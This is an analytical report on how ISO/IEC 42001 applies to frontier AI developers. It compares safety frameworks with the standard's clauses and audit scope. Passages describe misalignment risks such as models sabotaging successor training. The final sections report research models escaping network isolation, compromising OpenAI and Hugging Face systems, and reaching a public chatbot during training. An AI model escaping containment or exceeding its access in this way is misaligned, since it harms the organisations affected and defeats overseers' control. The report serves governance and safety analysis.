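# Does ISO/IEC 42001 fit frontier and general-purpose AI developers?

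## What the standard requires and what frontier developers do about severe risks

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. Independent firms called certification bodies can audit an organisation and certify that it meets those requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023.

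Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and have no fixed use. Since 2023 these companies have written their own policies on the most severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons. The standard and the company policies were developed largely separately, and it is disputed whether an organisation that meets the standard has dealt with the risks that the policies address.

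### The standard

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC committee, wrote the 51-page standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023). The European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, so the 2023 wording is still current.

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its structure from ISO's older management standards, among them ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. These standards share clause numbers and much of their language. They also follow the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation decides what to achieve and what could go wrong, carries out the plan, checks the results, fixes what failed, and repeats the process. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first standard to set requirements of this kind for AI. Clauses 1 to 3 contain the scope, references and definitions, and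 clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. An organisation must meet all of these requirements to be certified, according to *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide for clients from the certification body Schellman.

| Clause | Stage of the cycle | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Plan | Work out what its AI systems are for, its own role, who has a stake in them, and what the management system covers |
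| 5 Leadership | Plan | Have top management issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources |
| 6 Planning | Plan | Set objectives and risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and societies |
| 7 Support | Plan | Provide competent staff, internal communication and controlled records |
| 8 Operation | Do | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes |
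| 9 Performance evaluation | Check | Measure results, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Act | Correct failures to meet the requirements, remove their causes, keep improving the system |

Clause 6 has the most bearing on severe risks. The organisation must first establish criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and, where it can, estimates a realistic likelihood. It compares the results with its criteria, decides which risks to treat first and chooses measures against them. The designated management must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. A separate impact assessment covers how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. The standard specifies no numbers for any of these steps, and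 the organisation chooses its own risk criteria.

The measures are called controls, meaning anything that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a device or a review before release. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. Konfirmity, a compliance vendor, gives the objectives' subjects as AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and third-party relationships. No severe risk has its own heading. Konfirmity also warns customers against the common mistake of treating Annex A as a checklist rather than a catalogue to choose from.

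The organisation records its choice in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A hospital that buys all its AI tools might leave out controls on designing models and would write down why. If the 38 controls are not enough to treat a risk the organisation has identified, it has to work out what other controls it needs, and it can design them itself. A frontier developer could use this provision to add safeguards against biological misuse that Annex A does not specifically list.

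Annex B gives guidance on implementing the Annex A controls. Both annexes are normative, which makes them part of the standard's requirements, although an organisation only has to consider the guidance in B. Annexes C and D are background reading. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability, and Annex D discusses using the management system in different sectors.

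### Requirements on an organisation and requirements on a product

Bicycle helmets show the difference between certifying a company and certifying its product. A helmet maker can hold an ISO 9001 certificate, which means an auditor has checked that the firm sets quality objectives, trains its staff, inspects its output, investigates complaints and corrects the causes of problems. A helmet standard applies to the helmet itself. A laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head, drops both onto an anvil and measures the shock, and the helmet fails if the shock exceeds a fixed limit.

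A helmet can pass or fail the drop test whether or not its maker has a management system certified to ISO 9001. The certificate still has some value because the laboratory tests only a few samples. How the firm is run affects whether later helmets match those samples and whether anyone acts when a customer reports a cracked shell.

Some standards prescribe a process but tie it to one class of product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, which gives any organisation general principles for managing risk, with ISO 14971, which covers medical devices and the harm they can do to patients.

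ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001. According to Dhiman, it governs how an organisation establishes, operates and improves its AI governance, and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. An auditor can establish that a company has risk criteria and compares its assessments with them, but the standard contains no test that a model could pass or fail.

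### The severe risks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, severe risks include foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

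Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to do them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' published policies. The three most common concerns are that a model might help someone develop biological weapons, automate or strengthen cyberattacks, or do AI research at the level of a human expert. The last of these would speed up the arrival of every other dangerous capability.

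Third-party misuse happens when someone outside the company uses such a capability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one case, in which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. These people might get past a product's safeguards, or they might obtain the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) and run it themselves.

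Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend, and it can occur without a malicious user. Anthropic is concerned about an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets, with enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to commit sabotage. In the near term, the company expects this concern to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. OpenAI addresses much of the same risk under the term "loss of control", meaning the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

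Dangerous capabilities, misuse and misalignment overlap. The ability to find and exploit software flaws causes damage only when a person misuses it or a misaligned model uses it. Misuse and misalignment need different safeguards. For example, a filter on a public chat product does little to stop a model from secretly tampering with its developer's code.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, at what capability level it acts, and how. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since followed. Governments also pushed for these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on the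 idea.

In the basic approach, a developer names a severe risk and works out how a model could bring it about. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that outcome meaningfully more likely, and tests models against the threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, and stops if they are not good enough.

OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons follows this pattern. A model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three risk tiers when it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that serve as proxies for that ability, and it decides in advance which scores would be significant. Some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but they cannot establish that it has, so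 OpenAI also weighs evidence from outside evaluators and from experts who try to get harmful help from the model. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI has at times treated the model as if it had. If the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk.

METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

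Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, has also weakened its promise to stop. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI judged that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not honour, but it left open whether the change will do good overall.

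*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies on many criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify. The frameworks are much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about which dangers count, but they are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether the standard reaches these risks

ISO and IEC present the standard as applicable to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that utilise AI, "regardless of size, type and nature". The text gives this some support. It names AI developers among the roles that an organisation may have. It defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", and leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk suited to its context. The impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the list of controls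 is open-ended. At least one frontier developer finds the standard relevant, since OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. (That is a looser claim than conformity, which an auditor could check.)

Critics reply that ISO/IEC 42001 was written for a different kind of technology. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list it among the standards that primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular job, and that largely predate general-purpose models. The standard's wording is better evidence for this than its publication date, December 2023, which is three months after Anthropic's first framework. Clause 6 requires the organisation to determine its risks according to an AI system's domain, application and intended use, and the organisation's context. For a system that scores loan applications, those facts cover most of what matters: who applies, what the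 score decides, and whom an error hurts. But a general-purpose model has too many uses to list this way, and its most dangerous ability may be one that its developer did not intend.

Another complaint is that the standard changes too slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Dhiman, who tries to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with American guidance and EU law, concedes that the gap between all three and general-purpose AI is widening.

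Standards can still be useful to frontier developers even if ISO/IEC 42001 falls short. Ziosi and colleagues (2025) credit international risk management standards with a mature vocabulary and a strong emphasis on organisations justifying their criteria. They find that frontier safety frameworks often don't state what the developer means by risk or why it set a threshold where it did. Their memo focuses on ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, and leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. Its findings still partly apply, because ISO/IEC 42001 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing risk. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) took a similar view in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, which keeps the general guidance and adapts it to the issues that developers of general-purpose models face.

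Much of this disagreement could remain even if everyone read the text the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a frontier developer to put biological weapons at the top of its risk criteria, but its wording does not single them out. It is harder to say how far the general duties to assess consequences for societies and consider foreseeable misuse would lead a reluctant developer to give them the same priority, and whether an auditor would notice if it did not.

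### The example developer

The example developer, a company invented to make that question concrete, trains general-purpose models and releases three flagship models a year. Customers use the models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Because the requests go through its servers, the company can monitor the traffic and cut off an abuser.

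The company has also released one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The company cannot monitor that use or take the model back. It uses another model only internally, so that model has no customers.

The example developer also has a new, unreleased model that is close to the biological-weapons threshold in the company's own safety framework. A model reaches that threshold when it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer would like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its managers have to decide what to do about this model whether or not they get one.

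## Matching a frontier safety framework to the standard's clauses

The example developer already has a safety framework and must decide how to relate it to the management system it wants certified. It could keep the two separate, with the safety team maintaining the framework as a public promise and the compliance team writing other policies for the auditor. Or it could make the framework part of the system by referring to it in the AI policy (clause 5.2), using the framework's thresholds as risk criteria (6.1.2) and listing the safeguards in the Statement of Applicability.

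Whether the framework is part of the management system affects what an auditor can object to. Under clause 9.2, internal auditors check the system against both the standard and the organisation's own requirements for that system. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities before every flagship release, then skips the tests once. If the framework is part of the system, the lapse is a nonconformity, the ISO term for a failure to meet a requirement, and clause 10 obliges the company to deal with it. Otherwise, the company has broken a public promise but may still satisfy the standard.

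### The mapping

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that recur, in different wording, across twelve frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of capabilities, the timing of evaluations, accountability, and updates to the policy. All twelve frameworks cover accountability and updates, and eleven cover weight security. Only seven commit to full elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough that the results do not understate its abilities.

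METR's comparison dates from December 2025, when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. The current version is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI splits its commitments between two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its main rules on severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to legal duties in California and the EU, as OpenAI (2026) explained on publishing it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* was under way.

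In the table, "required" means a developer could not get a certificate without something that does the element's job. "Permitted but not required" means the standard allows the element, but a developer could get a certificate without it. "No place" means the element falls outside what a management system governs. An Annex A control counts as required if a frontier developer would struggle to justify leaving it out.

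| Framework element | Example from a current framework | Clause or control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and activities covered | Anthropic: public models, plus internal ones that add significant risk | 4.3 | Permitted but not required |
| Misuse by others | OpenAI: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation | 6.1.4 | Required |
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI: "High" and "Critical" levels | 6.1.2 | Permitted but not required |
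| Misalignment | OpenAI: risk tiers for loss of control | 6.1.2 | Permitted but not required |
| Full elicitation in tests | OpenAI: elicitation designed to detect threshold abilities | A.6.2.4 | Permitted but not required |
| Timing of assessments | Anthropic: a risk report every three to six months | 8.2, 9.1 | Required |
| Weight security | Anthropic: protections against theft | 6.1.3 | Permitted but not required |
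| Deployment safeguards | Anthropic: filters on dangerous requests, bug bounties | 6.1.3, A.6.2.5 | Permitted but not required |
| Halting deployment | OpenAI: no release at "High" without sufficient safeguards | A.6.2.5 | Permitted but not required |
| Halting development | Anthropic: delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | 6.1.3, 8.1 | Permitted but not required |
| Responsible officer | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | 5.3, A.3.2 | Required |
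| Board oversight | OpenAI: a safety committee of the board | 5.3, 9.3 | Permitted but not required |
| Staff reports of concerns | Anthropic: anonymous or named reports | A.3.3 | Required |
| Incident communication | OpenAI: external reporting | A.8.4 | Required |
| Updating the framework | OpenAI: update and approval process | 6.3 | Required |
| Internal review | Anthropic: regular review of how it applies the policy | 9.2, 9.3 | Required |
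| Outside review of risk findings | Anthropic: published commentary by independent experts | 9.1 | Permitted but not required |
| Correcting breaches | Anthropic: investigation and corrective action | 10.2 | Required |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic: safeguards that every frontier developer should have | None | No place |

Most of the rows marked required concern how the company runs itself, while those about a model's abilities, and how the developer should respond to them, are mostly marked permitted. The row on deployment safeguards is borderline because the standard requires a developer to treat the risks it judges unacceptable but lets it choose the treatment, and no clause mentions a filter or a bug bounty. The timing row is also borderline because clause 8.2 requires repeated risk assessments, but the developer sets the interval and could repeat the assessment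 without running a new test on the model.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are the only element that matches no clause of the standard. A management system governs one organisation, so an auditor of that organisation cannot check what its competitors ought to do.

### Officers and boards

Clause 5 assigns its duties to top management, the people who direct and control the organisation at the highest level. Clause 5.3 requires them to make someone responsible for ensuring that the AI management system meets the standard and for reporting to them on how well it works.

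Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer easily fits the role described in clause 5.3. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees resources, receives reports of noncompliance and interprets the policy where it is unclear. Together with the chief executive, the officer decides whether a risk assessment is good enough. But a compliance manager with no authority to stop a release could also fit the clause, because the standard lets the company decide the person's seniority and powers.

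The board's role is harder to match to the standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a board to oversee top management. ISO 31000, by contrast, separates the managers who handle risk from the bodies that oversee them, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve each risk report, then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This oversight is modest, and a developer could be certified with less.

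### Reporting of concerns

Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system throughout the system's life cycle. That includes development, so an engineer at the example developer could use the process to report concerns about the unreleased model. Annex B recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified investigators with real powers, escalation to management and protection from reprisals.

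Anthropic's policy includes most of this and is more specific about who receives complaints. Staff can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An updated procedure published in March 2026 lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026).

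In one respect, the standard is broader than Anthropic's channel, which is for potential noncompliance with the company's policy. A.3.3 covers concerns about the organisation's role, so it would include an employee's concern that the policy is too weak, even if the company is following it. A developer that cites its existing channel as meeting this control should therefore check that the channel accepts complaints about the policy itself.

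### Planned changes

Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to plan any changes to its management system. Frontier developers can meet this requirement fairly easily. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect and logs the differences. OpenAI's 2026 framework has a section on change management that covers updates, approval and assessment of the framework.

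A company can weaken its rules and still satisfy clause 6.3, which requires only that changes go through the proper steps. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely. Whether or not its reason is good, the change went through the proper steps and so satisfies the clause. The same is true of the larger change in February, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to keep its own risks acceptable.

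An auditor might instead cite clause 10.1, which requires a company to continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its AI management system. But the company could argue that a promise it can keep is more suitable than one it cannot, and an auditor seems unlikely to overrule its board on that.

### Incident communication

Under control A.8.4, an organisation must have a documented plan for telling users of its AI system about incidents. This is one of the few places where the standard requires more than frontier frameworks usually contain, since incident communication is not among METR's nine elements. OpenAI's framework does cover it, with steps for detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting.

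Control A.8.4 is straightforward to apply to the example developer's API, because the company knows its customers and can write to them. It is harder to apply to the open-weight model, because the company does not know who is running it. The internal model's users are the company's own staff, so if that model tampered with the training of its successor, the developer could satisfy the control's wording by telling its engineers. Annex B advises organisations to understand their obligations to notify other interested parties, which could include regulators. But a developer that wants to warn governments or rival companies about a dangerous failure has to write that into its plan itself.

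### Audits, reviews and corrections

Clause 9 requires a company to carry out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. In an internal audit, impartial auditors establish whether the management system meets its requirements and whether the company follows it. In a management review, top managers look at the audit results, past failures and changes in the company's circumstances, and decide what to alter.

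Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. About once a year, it also commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy says this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which also fairly describes much of an ISO audit. If Anthropic included its policy in a certified management system, this review and the ISO audit would overlap heavily.

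The outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is a different kind of check, because the reviewers judge whether the conclusions are right. The policy requires this review when a report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and redacts information that an outside researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

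OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. ISO/IEC 42001 would allow a developer to use such assessments in its performance evaluation, but does not require them.

An internal auditor can still face substantive questions. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the duty to get an outside review applies to reports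 that cover models over the threshold. An auditor would therefore have to work out whether a determination about the company's trajectory triggers that duty.

Clause 10.2 requires an organisation to correct a failure and deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar failures, and later review whether the fix worked. Anthropic gave a good example in October 2024 when it listed its own lapses under the first version of its policy. One round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best answer. Anthropic began tracking the elicitation gaps systematically. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, because it believed that rushing made the tests worse.

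Clause 10.2 would allow both fixes, since it lets an organisation change its management system where necessary. That is reasonable when the original rule was bad, but it also lets a company correct a breach by relaxing the rule. The auditor will still find a complete record of the breach, the cause and the remedy.

The clause also applies only when a developer has failed to meet a requirement. If the example developer followed all its procedures but its new model later shows an ability that nobody tested for, there may be no nonconformity. The discovery would then fall under clause 8.2, as a reason to reassess the risks.

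### Halting development

No clause requires a developer to stop training a model. ISO 31000 lists deciding not to start or continue an activity as one way of treating a risk, and a developer could choose that treatment under clause 6.1.3. It could also write a stopping rule into its process controls under clause 8.1, such as a rule that training stops if a model reaches the biological-weapons threshold before the safeguards are ready. Continuing to train in that case would be a nonconformity. If a developer has no such rule, its designated managers can accept the remaining risk and training can continue.

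OpenAI's higher threshold works much like a stopping rule, because a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards while it is still in development, whatever the release plans. The rule has already applied to a model called Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Clause 8.1 could accommodate such a checkpoint with little adaptation, although OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

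Anthropic's position is more conditional, now that it has dropped its original commitment to pause. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises delay in two scenarios, both involving models over the threshold for automated AI research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

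Anthropic has since used some of that freedom, or at least acted consistently with it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing release is different from stopping or pausing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also argued for a slower pace and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

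The example developer would benefit from writing down the conditions for stopping, and who decides, before the new model's final test results arrive. ISO/IEC 42001 can then help hold the company to what it wrote.

### The Oxford Martin comparison

The closest published work to this exercise is an October 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues, issued through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards, including ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards. They explicitly left ISO/IEC 42001 out of detailed analysis because risk management is only one part of a management system.

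They found that companies' frameworks usually start from a fixed list of dangers and include little about how to discover others. The companies rely heavily on model evaluations, but rarely explain how a score translates into the likelihood or severity of harm, or how they combine several kinds of evidence. Most frameworks are vague about resources. Companies promise updates, whereas the standards call for continual improvement in how well the whole system works.

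Ziosi and colleagues found few practical measures for frontier AI in the standards. Third-party stress-testing, early-warning tests that trigger a deeper assessment, misuse filters and staged releases were all rare. The general risk standards did not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, though some frameworks did.

These findings apply to ISO/IEC 42001 only where its clauses match those of the standards in the memo. The finding on outside testing applies because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require such testing either. The finding on incidents mostly doesn't, since A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating them. Clauses 7.1 and 10.1 set requirements for resources and continual improvement, so a developer that brought its framework into the management system would have to fill the framework's gaps in those areas.

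The frameworks have also changed. Ziosi and colleagues wanted companies to explicitly address the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic's risk reports must now analyse that risk for each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The memo noted that Anthropic tied each safety level to a defined set of safeguards, but Anthropic no longer does this for future levels of capability because it found such lists too rigid. An auditor working from the 2026 text would have more reasoning to read and fewer fixed requirements to check.

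### The rows that fit badly

Clause 4.3 lets the developer decide what the management system covers, so it might certify its API and leave out the internal model. Intended use is hard to define for a general-purpose model. Clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, allows a strict capability threshold, a lax one or none, and the developer also chooses the tests. The same risk assessment can cover misalignment, but only if the developer thinks to include it.

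## Deciding whether training runs, research and internal use are covered

An auditor checks only what is within the scope of the AI management system, and the organisation sets that scope itself. A frontier developer's choice of scope determines whether the audit covers how it trains its models and uses them in research and internally, or only the products it sells.

### What clauses 4.1 to 4.3 allow

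Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to identify the internal and external issues that affect its management system. The organisation must consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determine its role in relation to them. Under clause 4.2, it identifies interested parties, such as customers and regulators, and their requirements, then decides which of those requirements the management system will address. Under clause 4.3, it uses these findings to set and document the management system's boundaries.

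None of the three clauses specifies an activity that must be in scope. An auditor can ask for evidence that a company considered its research division, and can object if the reasoning is incoherent, but cannot point to wording that requires the company to include it.

This freedom has limits. All of clauses 4 to 10 apply inside the boundary, so a company cannot include its API and exempt it from internal audits. The law may also affect the decision. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer under that law that leaves internal use out of its management system should expect an auditor to ask why, although it could answer that its lawyers handle the duty separately. Finally, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, forbids them to describe a certificate's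 scope misleadingly.

The most practical limit is that if a product inside the boundary relies on something outside it, clause 8.1 requires the company to control what comes in.

Many organisations can set the scope of certification without much difficulty. A bank can certify its loan-scoring system and leave out the chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays, because the two have little to do with each other. A frontier developer's scope is more likely to include some stages of a single model's life and exclude others. The same model might be in training in March, in use by staff in May and on sale in July.

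Ziosi and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of open problems that frontier AI blurs the roles organisations must determine under the standard. Microsoft and Google both produce and provide AI systems, and customers who retrain a model start to look like producers. The survey found limited practical guidance on drawing boundaries and no standard way to list dependencies when setting the scope, which creates blind spots where components connect. Their 2025 memo recommended that future frontier standards tailor risk assessment to a model's expected applications. That would help with an API, but a model still in training may not have an expected application yet.

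### Four activities

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. A developer that sells its own models will find it hard to exclude pretraining from the audit. Annex A includes controls on documenting a system's development and on the origin and quality of its data, and an auditor of the API would ask how the company applied them to the underlying model. The developer could treat its research division as a supplier. The auditor would then treat the trained model as a component from outside the company, and check the terms of the handover and the accompanying documents. The audit would not cover who had access to the model during training, whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities along the way, or any training runs that never led to a product.

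A developer that excludes pretraining also has to make clear whether the exclusion extends to later stages such as reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model often uses software tools, so it can take harmful actions while still in training.

Research is the easiest activity to leave out of scope, because research models have no customers and many never will. But some research supports product decisions. If the example developer relies on its researchers' biological-weapons tests when it decides whether to release a model, those tests help verify the product and so fall within scope under control A.6.2.4. An auditor would trace the evidence for the last release back to its source. Experiments with no planned release would stay out of scope, along with any hazards they create.

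Safety research can create such hazards too, including the dangerous-capability tests that frontier safety frameworks rely on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would show the full risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

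Leaving out internal deployment is harder to justify. Clause 4.1 covers the AI systems an organisation uses as well as those it develops, so a developer whose engineers work with an unreleased model must recognise that it is also a user. An auditor would ask which AI systems staff use, what each can access and why any are out of scope. If engineers use the internal model to write code for the certified API, control A.4.4 requires the company to document the model as a tool. The company could still exclude the model's other internal uses from scope.

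Excluding internal use from the scope would leave out a good source of evidence about how models behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and started monitoring whole sessions as well as single actions before restoring limited access. If internal use were out of scope, the standard would not require a developer to record such failures or correct their causes.

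Commercial products are the one activity that a developer is unlikely to exclude altogether, since customers are often the people asking for the certificate. But it can choose among them. The example developer could include the API and omit its open-weight model, in which case the audit would not cover the one release it cannot take back. An auditor would ask which models and services the scope covers, and whether new models join it automatically. (The precise wording matters to customers, who may assume that a certificate for one service covers the whole company.)

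### How models can cause harm before release

A thief can copy a model's weights from a research cluster as soon as they exist, then run the model without the public product's filters and monitoring. A scope limited to the product would cover the copies of the weights that serve customers, but not those on research machines. A separate information security certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 could fill part of this gap if its scope includes the research cluster.

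Agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can also do damage inside the company that develops them. When OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model's actions can now directly affect the company's development and operating systems. OpenAI monitors these models particularly for attempts to move data out or send confidential information to unauthorised recipients.

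Some of these agents do AI research. A model that writes training code or runs experiments can affect the next model, through an ordinary mistake or sabotage. If the audit's scope includes only products, the auditor might examine the new model but not the one that helped build it.

Evidence that a released product is safe does not settle these concerns. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, explains that research settings differ from customer settings, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Research can also run at a larger scale than public use. OpenAI gives the example of setting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

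### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research models. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training still found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, during a search task for which it was supposed to use a stored, offline copy of the web. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI had not reported any other unauthorised internet access by its models since announcing the new controls in August.

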